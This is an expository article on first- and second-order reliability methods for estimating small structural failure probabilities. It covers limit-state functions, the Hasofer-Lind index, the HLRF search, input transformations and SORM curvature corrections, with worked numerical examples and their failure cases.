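# First- and second-order reliability methods: approximating small failure probabilities, where they go wrong, and what that means for estimates of AI harm

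## The problem of computing a very small failure probability

The first-order and second-order reliability methods (FORM and SORM) approximate the probability that a structure fails. Structural engineers developed them in the 1970s and 1980s for bridges and buildings that should almost never fail, where there are too few collapses to estimate the probability by counting them. Both methods replace a difficult integral with a simpler geometric problem. They are still widely used. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) describes them as prevalent in structural applications, and Vořechovský (2022), in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*, calls them perhaps the most important results behind modern design codes.

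### From a safety margin to an integral

Computing a failure probability requires a rule that separates failure from survival and a probability distribution for the uncertain quantities. Engineers write the rule as a limit-state function g, which is positive when the structure is safe and zero or negative when it fails. In the simplest case, g = R − S, where R is resistance and S is load. The points where g equals zero form the limit-state surface, which in this case is the straight line R = S.

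Suppose a steel rod has a strength R that averages 50 kilonewtons with a standard deviation of 4, and carries a load S that averages 30 with a standard deviation of 3. If both are normal and independent, R − S is also normal, with mean 20 and standard deviation √(4² + 3²) = 5. The rod fails when R − S falls below zero, which is four standard deviations below its mean. The failure probability is therefore exactly Φ(−4), about 1 in 32,000, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

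Few real structures are so obliging. With many uncertain quantities x (strengths, dimensions, loads) and joint density f(x), the failure probability is

p = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over all x with g(x) ≤ 0.

The failure probability is the density added up over every combination of values at which the structure fails, but nobody has a formula for that region. *Structural reliability analysis using deterministic finite element programs* (Beck and da Rosa, 2006) linked a reliability routine to ANSYS, a commercial program that divides a structure into small elements and solves for the forces and displacements in them. The program runs once for each combination of inputs and returns one value of g. An engineer can therefore check whether a particular combination fails, but cannot see the whole boundary between failure and safety. Numerical integration on a grid is infeasible, since twenty variables at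 ten values each would require 10²⁰ runs.

The p in this integral is also a probability under the stated model, so it does not account for errors by the designer or ways of failing that g leaves out.

### Why counting is so expensive

Without a formula, the obvious approach is crude Monte Carlo, which draws random cases from f, runs the model on each, and reports the share that fail. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the surface, and Vrouwenvelder (2014) notes that it is not sensitive to the number of random variables. However, it needs many model runs when failure is rare.

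With n runs, the standard deviation of the estimate relative to p is √((1−p)/(np)), the expression that appears in *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* (2025). Setting this equal to a tolerated relative error δ and solving for n gives

n ≈ (1−p)/(pδ²).

For p of one in a million and δ of 10%, n is about 100 million, because reaching a δ of 10% takes roughly 100 observed failures. If each finite-element run lasts ten minutes, 100 million runs would take one machine about 1,900 years, or a thousand machines nearly two years.

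Stopping early usually produces an estimate of zero. With 100,000 runs and the same p, the chance of seeing no failures is about 90%. *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risks, explains that zero is a poor estimate, even though it is off by only a millionth, because what matters is the error relative to p, which is 100%. A designer choosing between a structure that fails once in ten thousand cases and one that fails once in a million needs to tell those probabilities apart, even though they differ by only about 0.0001.

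If 100,000 runs produce no failures, the analyst can be fairly confident that p is below 3 in 100,000. If p were that high, 100,000 runs would produce no failures only about 5% of the time. But this bound is thirty times the true value in the example, and only more runs will lower it.

### Distance from the origin

FORM and SORM avoid the counting by moving the problem into standard normal space, where every uncertain quantity becomes an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. For the rod, u₁ = (R − 50)/4 and u₂ = (S − 30)/3 measure how many standard deviations the strength and load lie from their averages. The limit-state function becomes g = 20 + 4u₁ − 3u₂, and the distance from the origin to the line g = 0 is 20/√(4² + 3²) = 4, the same 4 as before. The nearest point on the line is (−3.2, 2.4), where strength and load are both 37.2 kN. If the rod fails, its strength and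 load are most likely to be near these values.

If a quantity is not normally distributed, the analyst maps each of its values to the standard normal value that has the same probability of being exceeded. For example, a wind load with a 1 in 741 chance of being exceeded maps to u = 3. Dependent quantities need more elaborate transformations, such as one that transforms the variables in order, each conditional on those before it. A valid transformation leaves the failure probability unchanged, but it can turn a failure boundary that is straight in the original units into a curved one.

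Vořechovský gives two cautions about this step. First, engineers often know only each quantity's own distribution and the correlations between the quantities, and many joint distributions fit that information. Second, the failure point nearest the origin in the new space need not be the most likely failure point under the original density.

The advantage of working in standard normal space is its symmetry. In n dimensions, the density at a point is (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−r²/2), where r is the point's distance from the origin. Ditlevsen and Madsen (2005) point out in *Structural Reliability Methods* that the density is therefore the same everywhere on a sphere around the origin. In one dimension, the probability of landing beyond a distance β on one side is Φ(−β). The table gives values of this probability and the number of samples crude Monte Carlo would need to confirm each one.

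| β | Φ(−β) | Roughly | Crude Monte Carlo runs for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0228 | 1 in 44 | 4,300 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 1 in 741 | 74,000 |
| 4 | 0.0000317 | 1 in 32,000 | 3.2 million |
| 5 | 0.000000287 | 1 in 3.5 million | 350 million |
| 6 | 0.00000000099 | 1 in a billion | 100 billion |

The failure probability falls faster as the distance β grows. Increasing β from 2 to 3 divides the probability by 17, and increasing it from 5 to 6 divides it by about 290. A small error in β therefore changes the computed probability by a larger factor when the failure is rarer. At β = 5, understating the distance by 0.1, or 2%, raises the computed probability by two thirds. Building codes work in this range, and the targets in the Joint Committee on Structural Safety's *Target Reliability* run from 3.1 to 4.7.

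In two dimensions, the failure probability depends on the shape of the boundary as well as its distance from the origin. If failure means crossing a straight line at distance β, the probability is still Φ(−β) whichever way the line faces, because we can rotate the axes until only one coordinate matters. That is why the rod gave the same answer both times. If failure instead means falling outside a circle of radius 3, the probability is exp(−3²/2), about 1.1%, which is eight times the probability for a straight line at the same distance.

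### How engineers came to use the distance

Designers long handled uncertainty with a factor of safety, the ratio of capacity to demand, which they set by judgement. In papers of 1947 and 1956, Alfred Freudenthal argued for treating loads and capacities as probability distributions instead. Engineers were slow to adopt the idea. Ditlevsen and Madsen attribute this to how hard it was at the time to compute with complete probability models, and to a narrow interpretation of probability that left little room for an engineer's judgement about uncertainties other than physical fluctuation.

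C. Allin Cornell's 1969 paper defined a reliability index that needs only means and standard deviations. The index is the mean of the safety margin divided by its standard deviation. For the rod this gives 20/5 = 4, which is exactly right. When g was not linear, engineers replaced it with a linear approximation at the means of the inputs, and the result then depended on how they happened to write g.

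Haukaas gives a small example of this in *A short course on Structural Reliability*. Resistance R averages 30 and load S averages 20, with standard deviations of 5 and 10 and a correlation of 0.5. Failure means that load exceeds resistance, which can be written as R − S, ln(R/S) or 1 − S/R falling below zero. The mean-based index is 1.15, 0.92 and 1.13 for these three forms. Using Φ to convert the indices gives failure probabilities of about 12%, 18% and 13% for the same event. Ditlevsen and Madsen give a more extreme example by replacing the limit-state function g with its cube. The cube is negative exactly when g is, but the index drops to a third of its value. An index of 3 would become 1, raising the estimated failure probability of the same structure from 1 in 741 to 1 in 6.

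A. M. Hasofer and Niels Lind solved this problem in 1974 by defining the reliability index as the distance from the origin to the limit-state surface. Every correct way of writing g has the same surface, and so gives the same distance. Alfredo Ang and Cornell fully developed the older method in a paper published that same year, and acknowledged its flaw in a discussion at the end. According to Der Kiureghian's *Structural and System Reliability*, Hasofer and Lind had published their solution four months earlier.

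The distance still ignores curvature, as the circle shows. In 1984 Karl Breitung derived a correction for curvature that becomes exact in the limit as the surface moves away from the origin. In *Is it time to adjust the sails?*, Breitung explains that he came to view the failure region as near infinity rather than far from the origin, which let him use asymptotic analysis. The failure surfaces of real structures are at finite distances, and *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) notes that the formula is less accurate for small to moderate β.

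### What has to be true for the shortcut to work

FORM finds the design point, which is the point on the limit-state surface nearest the origin, at distance β. It then approximates the surface by its tangent plane at that point, which gives a failure probability of Φ(−β). This takes perhaps a few dozen model runs, whereas counting failures in random samples would take millions. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the shape of the surface.

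The surface has to be nearly flat near the design point, where most of the failure probability lies. In two dimensions, with a straight boundary at distance 4 from the origin, about 99% of the failure probability lies within one unit of the boundary, and 95% lies within two units to either side of the design point. A bend in the surface can change the result a good deal inside this region, but hardly at all farther out. Ditlevsen and Madsen say that realistic structures often have surfaces that are "almost plane" in this sense. But *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021), a survey and benchmark of newer methods, describes severe limitations when the limit-state function is strongly nonlinear or when there are several failure modes.

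The method also works only if one design point dominates, so multiple failure modes pose a separate difficulty. A structure may have two different ways of failing, each with its own nearest point, and a search that stops at the first point it finds leaves the second out of the sum. If it stops at the more distant of the two, it misses the larger share of the probability. Breitung therefore insists that a correct asymptotic calculation must find all the points at the minimum distance.

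Finally, the curvatures must not add up to a large total over many dimensions. A surface in a hundred variables can bend in ninety-nine directions at the design point, with each bend so slight that it seems harmless on its own. Ditlevsen and Madsen therefore define "almost plane" using the sum of the curvatures over all directions rather than the largest one.

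## The first-order method: find the most likely failure and draw a plane there

The answer from a linear approximation depends on where the analyst fits the plane. Cornell's index in effect uses a plane fitted around the average case, while FORM uses one fitted at the most likely failure, which the analyst has to find first.

### The older method: linearising at the mean

*Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) describes Cornell's index as the mean of g divided by its standard deviation, both computed from a linear approximation of g around the input means μ. The mean of g is then roughly g(μ), and its variance is roughly ∇g Σ ∇gᵀ, where ∇g is the row vector of g's partial derivatives at μ and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs.

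*Topics in Structural Reliability*, Song's lecture notes at Seoul National University, gives a case where this goes wrong. X₁ has mean 5 and variance 4, X₂ has mean 10 and variance 25, and their covariance is 5. The structure fails when X₁² + 3X₂ falls below zero. At the means this function equals 55 and its slopes are 10 and 3, so the variance of its linear approximation is 10²×4 + 2×10×3×5 + 3²×25 = 925. The index is 55/√925 = 1.81.

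Dividing the function by X₁² gives 1 + 3X₂/X₁². Since X₁² is positive, the new function is negative in exactly the same cases. Its value at the means is 2.2, its slopes are −0.48 and 0.12, and its variance is 0.706, so the index is 2.62. Φ converts the two indices to failure probabilities of 0.035 and 0.0044 for the same event. If X₁ and X₂ are jointly normal, numerical integration gives about 0.0090, so the first estimate is about four times the correct value and the second is about half of it.

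The product rule of calculus explains the discrepancy. Multiplying g by a positive function h gives a product with gradient h∇g + g∇h. The first term points in the same direction as ∇g, but the second does not, and it is large at the means, where g is 55. On the limit-state surface, g is zero, so the second term vanishes and the tangent plane is the same for every smooth positive h.

Hasofer and Lind's distance does not depend on how g is written, because using it amounts to linearising g at the nearest point on the surface. In Song's example that point is near X₁ = 1.64 and X₂ = −0.90, a long way from the means of 5 and 10. Both forms of g give β = 2.28 and a probability of 0.011, which is still about a quarter too high because the surface is curved.

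Song also distinguishes a reliability index from a reliability method. An index such as Hasofer and Lind's original one uses only means and covariances, so it can rank designs but does not by itself determine a probability. Calculating the figure of 0.011 also required assuming that the variables were normal. FORM is a method because it uses the full distribution of the inputs.

### A calculation by hand

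*Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) lists four steps in FORM: transform the inputs, search for the most likely failure point, draw a plane there, and compute the probability. With normal inputs and a linear g, all four can be done by hand.

For example, a beam might have a normally distributed resistance R with mean 60 and standard deviation 6, and carry an independent, normally distributed load S with mean 30 and standard deviation 8. The beam fails when R − S falls to zero.

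To transform the inputs, write R = 60 + 6u₁ and S = 30 + 8u₂. In the new variables the limit-state function, which we can call G, is

G(u) = 30 + 6u₁ − 8u₂.

The slopes are 6 and −8, and the length of the slope vector is √(36 + 64) = 10. The distance from the origin to the line G = 0 is therefore 30/10 = 3. The shortest route to failure runs along the unit vector

α = −∇G/|∇G| = (−0.6, 0.8),

so the design point is 3α = (−1.8, 2.4). Back in the original units, R = 60 − 6×1.8 = 49.2 and S = 30 + 8×2.4 = 49.2. The most likely failure combines a resistance 1.8 standard deviations below average with a load 2.4 above. The surface is already a plane, so the third step changes nothing, and the failure probability is Φ(−3) = 0.00135.

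The components of α are the sensitivity factors. Their squares, which engineers call importance factors, are 0.36 and 0.64 and add up to 1. In this example the load accounts for 64% of the variance of the safety margin and the resistance for 36%. Finding the design point also gives α, which engineers can use to calculate how β will respond to a change in the design. For independent normal inputs, raising a mean by one unit changes β by −α/σ, and raising a standard deviation by one unit changes it by about −βα²/σ. Here an extra unit of average resistance adds 0.6/6 = 0.1 to β.

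Suppose the engineer can pay for either better quality control, which would cut the standard deviation of the resistance from 6 to 5, or better load data, which would cut the standard deviation of the load from 8 to 7. Better quality control would raise β to 3.18 and lower the failure probability to 0.00074. Better load data would raise β to 3.25 and lower the failure probability to 0.00057, so the load data is worth more.

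The same factors show which inputs an analyst can safely treat as constants. Fixing an input at its mean raises β to β/√(1 − α²), an increase of half a percent when α = 0.1. Fixing the resistance in this example raises β from 3 to 3.75, which makes the computed failure probability too low by a factor of 15.

### Transforming inputs that are not normal or not independent

Few inputs are as convenient as these. If they are independent, the analyst can convert each one separately by matching probabilities. If they are dependent, the analyst also has to describe how they vary together. Engineers increasingly do this with a copula, which is the part of a joint distribution that remains after setting aside each variable's own distribution. The two standard transformations have different requirements for the copula.

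The Rosenblatt transformation converts the variables in sequence. It turns x₁ into u₁ = Φ⁻¹(F₁(x₁)), where F₁ is the distribution function of the first variable. It then turns x₂ into u₂ = Φ⁻¹(F(x₂ | x₁)), using the distribution of the second variable given the value of the first, and so on. OpenTURNS's *Rosenblatt Transformation* specifies that the copula can be of any type, but *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) points out that the conditional distributions are often hard to compute.

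The Nataf transformation needs less information, just each variable's distribution and a table of correlations. The analyst converts each variable separately, zᵢ = Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(xᵢ)), assumes that the resulting z's are jointly normal, and removes their correlations with a matrix multiplication. The correlation between two z's generally differs from that between the original variables, so the analyst first has to find it by solving an integral equation. Song refers students to formulas that Liu and Der Kiureghian tabulated for common pairs of distributions.

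The assumption that the z's are jointly normal is a strong one. Lebrun and Dutfoy (2009) explain in *Do Rosenblatt and Nataf isoprobabilistic transformations really differ?* that it amounts to choosing a Gaussian copula, although engineers had long presented the method as a way to cope with incomplete information about dependence. Under a Gaussian copula, variables become less connected at more extreme levels. With a correlation of 0.5, when one load exceeds its 1-in-10 level, the other exceeds its own about 32% of the time, but at the 1-in-1,000 level the figure is about 5%. If a single storm drives both loads to extremes, the Nataf model will understate how often they are extreme together, and small failure probabilities depend on this part of the distribution.

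*Quadratic Point Estimate Method for Uncertainty Quantification with Dependent Non-Gaussian Inputs* (2026) likewise criticises the Gaussian copula as inflexible. A generalised Nataf transformation covers the wider elliptical family of copulas, which includes the Student-t. However, *A general framework for data-driven uncertainty quantification under complex input dependencies* (2017) warns that using this transformation outside that family gives biased failure probabilities. The software library in *Open TURNS* (2015) therefore selects the transformation according to the copula, and uses Rosenblatt when the copula is not elliptical.

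With the Rosenblatt transformation, n variables can be conditioned in n! orders, all equally valid, and each produces a different standard normal space. Lebrun and Dutfoy proved that with a Gaussian copula, the Rosenblatt and Nataf transformations are identical and changing the order only rotates the space. A rotation doesn't change β or the curvatures, but it changes the coordinates of the design point and therefore the importance factors. An engineer who finds that "the load contributes 64%" should check that the inputs were independent, because otherwise the percentage partly depends on the conditioning order.

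With other copulas, the order changes the FORM probability too. Meinen and Steenbergen (2025), in *Application of the Rosenblatt transformation in First-Order System Reliability approximations*, studied systems of two to ten components that fail if any component fails. They modelled the dependence within each component with a Frank copula, a non-Gaussian type that engineers use for quantities such as wave height and wind speed. In most cases, switching the order changed the estimated failure probability by 10% to 30%. With Gaussian copulas, the estimate also changed when different components used different orders, which can easily happen when different experts assess different parts of a flood defence. The true probability does not depend on the order, so these differences are entirely approximation error.

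### Searching for the design point

In the hand calculation a formula gave the nearest point directly. With a curved surface, and a g that exists only as a computer program, the analyst has to search. The usual procedure is the Hasofer-Lind-Rackwitz-Fiessler iteration (HLRF), named after Hasofer and Lind and after Rackwitz and Fiessler, who developed it further in 1978. From a current point uₖ, the next point is

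uₖ₊₁ = { [∇G(uₖ)·uₖ − G(uₖ)] / |∇G(uₖ)|² } ∇G(uₖ).

G(uₖ) is the value of the limit-state function at the current point, and ∇G(uₖ) is its vector of slopes there. Together they define a linear approximation to G, which equals zero on a plane. The vector ∇G(uₖ) at the end of the formula is perpendicular to that plane, and the factor in braces sets how far to move along it from the origin to reach the plane. Each step therefore moves to the point on the current plane nearest the origin, then fits a new plane there.

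Suppose the load in the beam example is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm is normal, with the same mean of 30 and standard deviation of 8. Then S = 28.99 exp(0.262u₂), and G(u) = 60 + 6u₁ − 28.99 exp(0.262u₂). The iteration starts from the origin and goes as follows.

| Step | u₁ | u₂ | Distance from origin | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31.0 |
| 1 | −1.99 | 2.51 | 3.20 | −7.9 |
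| 2 | −0.98 | 2.39 | 2.578 | −0.03 |
| 3 | −1.00 | 2.37 | 2.576 | −0.0002 |

The first step overshoots into the failure region because a lognormal load grows faster than the slopes at the origin suggest. By the third step the distance has settled at 2.576, which gives a failure probability of 0.0050. Changing only the shape of the load's distribution makes failure nearly four times as likely.

Haukaas gives the usual two tests for stopping the search. G must be close to zero relative to its starting value, so that the point lies on the surface, and the line from the origin to the point must meet the surface at a right angle.

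Each step needs one value of G and one set of slopes. If a program returns only G, estimating the slopes takes an extra run per variable, so a step with n variables takes n + 1 runs. Santos, Matioli and Beck (2012), in *New Optimization Algorithms for Structural Reliability Analysis*, compared search algorithms on 25 problems from the literature. On one of these, a five-storey frame with 21 random variables, HLRF found β = 2.67 after evaluating G and its slopes four times. With slopes estimated by extra runs, that would take 4×22 = 88 runs, whereas crude Monte Carlo would need about 26,000 for a 10% error.

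HLRF reportedly solved 72% of the 25 problems. Two of them show how fragile the search can be. Both have G = X₁³ + X₂³ − 18, with normal variables of standard deviation 5. When both means are 10, HLRF converges to β = 2.24 in seven steps. If one mean is changed to 9.9, it still has not converged after 100 steps, and its last point is at a distance of 1.17. A search with controlled step lengths finds the correct distance, 2.23. Using 1.17 as β would give a failure probability of 12% instead of 1.3%.

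This happens because a small sideways error near the design point tilts the next plane, which moves the next point sideways by βκ times the error, where κ is the curvature of the surface (one divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best). If the surface bends away from the origin, the point also lands on the opposite side of the design point each time. The error shrinks when βκ is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. In these two problems, βκ is about 7.6. The version with equal means avoids this only because its symmetry keeps every point exactly on the diagonal, so there is no sideways error to amplify.

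A natural remedy is to take shorter steps. In an example with G built from a parabola and a sine wave, Song finds that the first full HLRF step raises G from 7.87 to 12.68, away from failure, while half the step lowers it to 7.42. Zhang and Der Kiureghian's algorithm, in *Two Improved Algorithms for Reliability Analysis* (1995), scores each candidate point by adding a measure of its distance from the origin to a penalty for being off the surface, and shortens the step until the score falls sufficiently. They proved that the HLRF direction always lowers this score for small enough steps if the penalty is large enough, whereas nobody had a convergence proof for the original method. In one four-variable problem where plain HLRF fails, their algorithm reached β = 1.35 in six steps, with 17 evaluations of G and 7 of its slopes. Roudak et al. (2022) list many further repairs, including one based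 on chaos theory.

Step control makes the search settle, but it can settle in the wrong place. One of the problems that Santos and colleagues used has two standard normal variables and

G = 3 − (X₁ + X₂)/√2 − ½(X₁ − X₂)².

Starting from the origin, HLRF reaches a point at distance 3 in one step and stops. All six algorithms in the comparison stopped there, and the count of solved problems includes this one. The surface is a parabola that bends back towards the origin on both sides, and two points on it are only 1.66 from the origin. The point at distance 3 passes both stopping tests because the line from the origin meets the surface at a right angle there, but the neighbouring points on both sides are closer to the origin. FORM gives a failure probability of Φ(−3) = 0.00135, while numerical integration gives about 0.10, more than seventy times as much.

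*Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) traces this kind of error to the search's assumption that G decreases on the way to the most central failure point. Restarting the search from several places would have found the nearer points in this case, but it isn't guaranteed to work in general. On another problem in the comparison, all six algorithms failed at the start because the slopes at the means were zero, which gave them no direction to follow.

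### When the answer is exact

If the limit-state surface is a plane in standard normal space and the search has found the nearest point, Φ(−β) is the exact failure probability, however many variables there are. This is because a linear function c + a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ of independent standard normal variables is normal, with mean c and standard deviation √(a₁² + … + aₙ²), so the chance that it falls below zero is Φ(−β) with β = c/√(a₁² + … + aₙ²).

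If g is linear in the original variables and the inputs are jointly normal, correlated or not, the failure boundary is a plane in standard normal space. With other inputs, the transformation to that space can bend the boundary. Vořechovský finds that the Nataf transformation makes the function 7 − z₁ − 2z₂ strongly nonlinear, although its boundary is a straight line in the original variables. The beam with the lognormal load is a milder case. Its boundary R = S is straight on a plot of resistance against load, but in standard normal space it is the curve 60 + 6u₁ = 28.99 exp(0.262u₂), which bends towards the origin. Numerical integration gives a failure probability of 0.0053, so FORM's 0.0050 is about 5% too low.

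The transformation can also straighten a curved boundary. In another of the 25 problems, failure means that the product of two independent lognormal variables falls below 1,140. The boundary is a hyperbola in the original units, but taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of normal variables and the boundary into a straight line. FORM's β of 5.21 therefore gives the exact probability, about 1 in 11 million. In a problem with a weighted sum of six lognormal variables, the boundary is linear in the original units but curved after the transformation, and HLRF took 13 steps.

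An analyst who cannot see the surface cannot directly tell how flat it is. Ansys states in *First Order Reliability Method (FORM)* that the method "provides no measure of accuracy", such as a confidence level. The method also requires a unique design point and, for searches that use slopes, a smooth G. With crude Monte Carlo, the analyst can estimate the sampling error, which shrinks as the number of runs grows. FORM has no sampling error, and repeating the same search returns the same number. Its stopping tests check only that the search has reached a point where the surface is perpendicular to the line from the origin. Measuring the curvature there would give some indication of the error but would take more model runs.

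To find the error, someone has to compute the probability another way. *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) includes such a comparison. FORM code written by ChatGPT reached a failure probability of 0.00307 in six iterations, while ten million Monte Carlo runs gave 0.00287. The FORM result was 7% too high, a gap much larger than the Monte Carlo error of about 0.6%. The search converged without trouble here, as it did for the beam with the lognormal load and for the parabola where the answer was too low by a factor of more than seventy.

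## The second-order method and errors from nonlinearity

SORM starts from the same design point as FORM but fits a curved surface there instead of a plane, so it needs the second derivatives of G as well as the first. The correction works well when the surface bends gently, but some SORM formulas give values above 1, or no value at all, when it bends sharply towards the origin.

### From a plane to a paraboloid

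Near the design point u*, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates G by

G(u) ≈ ∇G·(u − u*) + ½(u − u*)ᵀH(u − u*),

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives at u*. There is no constant term because G is zero at the design point. Dividing by |∇G| turns the first term into β − α·u, where α is again the unit vector towards the design point.

The analyst then rotates the axes so that the last one, yₙ, points along α and the other n − 1 lie in the tangent plane. If aᵢⱼ are the entries of the rotated Hessian divided by |∇G|, the expansion becomes

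β − yₙ + ½ Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼyᵢyⱼ + (yₙ − β) Σᵢ aᵢₙyᵢ + ½aₙₙ(yₙ − β)²,

with i and j running from 1 to n − 1. Most versions of SORM drop the last two terms, a step that Adhikari (2004), in *Reliability Analysis Using Parabolic Failure Surface Approximation*, credits to a 1986 textbook by Madsen and colleagues. Close to the design point the surface stays near its tangent plane, so yₙ − β is about as small as the squares of the other coordinates, and the dropped terms are smaller still.

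One more rotation, within the tangent plane, removes the products of different coordinates. The approximate limit-state surface is then

yₙ = β + ½(κ₁y₁² + … + κₙ₋₁yₙ₋₁²).

This is a paraboloid, and the κ's are the principal curvatures. A positive κ bends the surface away from the origin and lowers the failure probability, while a negative κ does the opposite.

The surface for the beam with the lognormal load has only one curvature. At the design point, the slopes of G are 6 and −14.1, so the gradient has length 15.4. The only nonzero second derivative is −3.71, in the u₂ direction. The tangent line points along (0.92, 0.39), which gives κ = −3.71 × 0.39²/15.4 = −0.037. The surface bends towards the origin about as much as a circle of radius 27.

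### Breitung's formula and its refinements

Nobody has a simple exact formula for the probability beyond a general paraboloid, but a good approximation takes only a few lines. Hold y₁ to yₙ₋₁ fixed. Failure then requires yₙ to exceed β + t, where t = ½Σκᵢyᵢ², and the chance of that is Φ(−β − t). When β is large, Φ(−β − t) is close to Φ(−β)e^(−βt). Averaging e^(−βκᵢyᵢ²/2) over a standard normal yᵢ gives (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2), so all the directions together give

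p ≈ Φ(−β) × Π(1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2).

This is Breitung's 1984 formula. For the beam, βκ is −0.095 and the correction factor is 1.051, which raises FORM's estimate from 0.00500 to 0.00526. Numerical integration gives 0.00529, so the formula removes about nine tenths of FORM's error.

Hohenbichler and Rackwitz improved the exponential approximation in 1988. The logarithm of Φ(−β − t) does not fall at exactly the rate β as t increases from zero. It falls at the rate ψ = φ(β)/Φ(−β), where φ is the standard normal density. They therefore used

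p ≈ Φ(−β) × Π(1 + ψκᵢ)^(−1/2).

At β = 3, ψ is 3.28. The gap between ψ and β shrinks as β grows, so the two formulas converge. For the beam, the formula with ψ gives 0.00529, which is correct to three figures. Adhikari calls it possibly the best simple formula in the literature, then tries to improve on it by fitting an exponential to Φ(−β − t) by least squares over all positive t. At β = 3, his exponential decays at a rate of 3.54 and equals 0.00137 at t = 0, where the true value is 0.00135.

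Lars Tvedt's refinement keeps Breitung's result and adds two corrections. Zhao and Ono (1999), in *New Approximations for SORM*, set it out along with several of its rivals. With B(s) standing for Π(1 + sκᵢ)^(−1/2), it is

p ≈ Φ(−β)B(β) + c[B(β) − B(β+1)] + (β+1)c[B(β) − Re B(β+i)],

where c = βΦ(−β) − φ(β), i is the square root of −1, and Re takes the real part.

Breitung's formula is asymptotic. Enlarging the limit-state surface about the origin without changing its shape increases the distance β and the radii of curvature in proportion, so each βκᵢ stays the same. As β goes to infinity in this way, the ratio of the formula's value to the true probability goes to 1. The table shows this for a parabola in two dimensions with βκ = 1, using numerical integration for the true probability.

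| β | Breitung | Hohenbichler and Rackwitz | Tvedt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% too high | 4% too high | 4% too low |
| 3 | 3.2% too high | 0.8% too high | 0.2% too low |
| 5 | 1.3% too high | 0.3% too high | under 0.1% too low |

All three work well here by β = 3. But the theorem covers only the limit and gives no minimum β for a given shape. The parabola in the table is also an easy case, because it bends away from the origin and SORM's fitted surface matches it exactly.

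### Failure outside a circle

The circle of radius 3 is a much harder case. FORM gives 0.00135 for the probability of falling outside it, but the true value is 0.0111. The relative error grows with the radius, and at radius 5 FORM's estimate is too low by a factor of 13.

SORM also fails here. The circle curves towards the origin with κ = −1/3, which equals −1/β, so 1 + βκ is zero and Breitung's formula divides by zero. The Hohenbichler–Rackwitz formula takes the square root of 1 − 3.28/3, which is negative.

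Calculating the probability beyond the paraboloid more accurately would not help much either. The paraboloid in this case is the parabola y₂ = 3 − y₁²/6, and numerical integration gives a probability of 0.0034 beyond it, still less than a third of the true value. The parabola follows the circle near the design point but misses all the failures on the other sides.

The dropped terms explain part of this. If the analyst writes G = 9 − u₁² − u₂², the full second-order expansion is the circle itself, and the term that SORM drops, −(y₂ − 3)²/6, is the whole difference between the circle and the parabola. Keeping every second-order term would then give the exact answer. However, G = 3 − √(u₁² + u₂²) describes the same failure event, and its full second-order expansion is just the parabola. Using the full quadratic therefore brings back the weakness of Cornell's index, because the result depends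 on how the analyst writes g, even though the principal curvatures are the same either way.

A circle is an extreme case, but Breitung's formula can also be far off for shapes that are nearly circular. An ellipse that reaches 3 from the origin in one direction and 3.01 in the other has two design points, at opposite ends of the short axis, and 1 + βκ is 0.0066 at each. The formula gives 0.0166 for one end and 0.033 for both. The ellipse lies between circles of radius 3 and 3.01, so the true probability is between 0.0108 and 0.0111. The estimate is about three times the true probability even though the theorem fully applies to this shape, and the analyst could not detect the error from the output.

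A negative value of 1 + βκ is a useful warning that the search has not found the nearest point. If a surface curves towards the origin more sharply than the sphere centred on the origin through the same point, other points on the surface must be closer to the origin. The parabola on which all six search algorithms stopped at distance 3 has κ = −2 at that point, so 1 + βκ = −5. An analyst who computed the curvature would have known that the search had stopped in the wrong place.

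### Nine formulas on 5,520 problems

In 2021 four researchers compared nine second-order formulas on 5,520 test problems. Every test surface was exactly quadratic, so any error had to come from dropping terms or from the probability formula. The problems had 3 to 40 variables and β from 0.1 to 4. The researchers sorted them by the number of variables, the size and sign of the curvatures, the size of β, and whether the surface was a paraboloid or a more general quadratic.

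They scored each formula on capability, accuracy and robustness. Capability is the share of problems for which the formula returned a number between 0 and 1. Accuracy is one minus the average relative error, and robustness is one minus the standard deviation of those errors.

A high accuracy score doesn't mean that the estimated probability is close to the true one, because the researchers measured error in the logarithm of the probability. If the true value is one in a million, an estimate that is four times too high has an error of only 10% on this scale. The researchers also left out infeasible results and discarded the most extreme 5% of errors at each end.

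The formulas gave impossible answers in several cases. When the surface curved towards the origin in some directions and away from it in others, Breitung's formula and the Hohenbichler–Rackwitz formula gave probabilities above 1 for tight curves at β = 2, while Tvedt's gave complex numbers. Tvedt's and the Hohenbichler–Rackwitz formula also gave probabilities above 1 when there were many variables and negative curvatures. By contrast, Cai and Elishakoff's formula worked well for negative curvatures but broke down for positive ones. Overall, the refinements by Tvedt and by Hohenbichler and Rackwitz were more accurate than Breitung's formula but failed outright more often.

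One of the mixed problems is easy to check by hand. It has eight variables and seven curvatures of equal size, four negative and three positive. With β = 2 and a radius of curvature of 2.1, Breitung's formula gives

0.0228 × (0.048)^(−2) × (1.952)^(−3/2) ≈ 3.7,

where the correct probability is about 0.09. No one would believe a probability of 3.7. If the radius is 3 instead, the formula gives 0.095 and the correct value is about 0.06. That error is more dangerous because 0.095 looks perfectly reasonable.

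Some of the failures are weaker evidence against SORM than they appear, because part of the test set combined negative curvatures with a radius smaller than β, for example a radius of 1 at β = 4. In those problems, as with the parabola above, the point of expansion is not the nearest point on the surface. A correct search would not have stopped there, and SORM was not meant to be applied at such a point.

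The three newest methods, which keep the full quadratic expression, performed best overall. Two of them were the researchers' own. A saddlepoint method scored highest. It computes the distribution of the quadratic function from its cumulant generating function instead of approximating a paraboloid. Large curvatures reduced the accuracy of every method except this one and another that evaluates the distribution by numerical convolution. Breitung's formula became more accurate as β grew, as the theory predicts.

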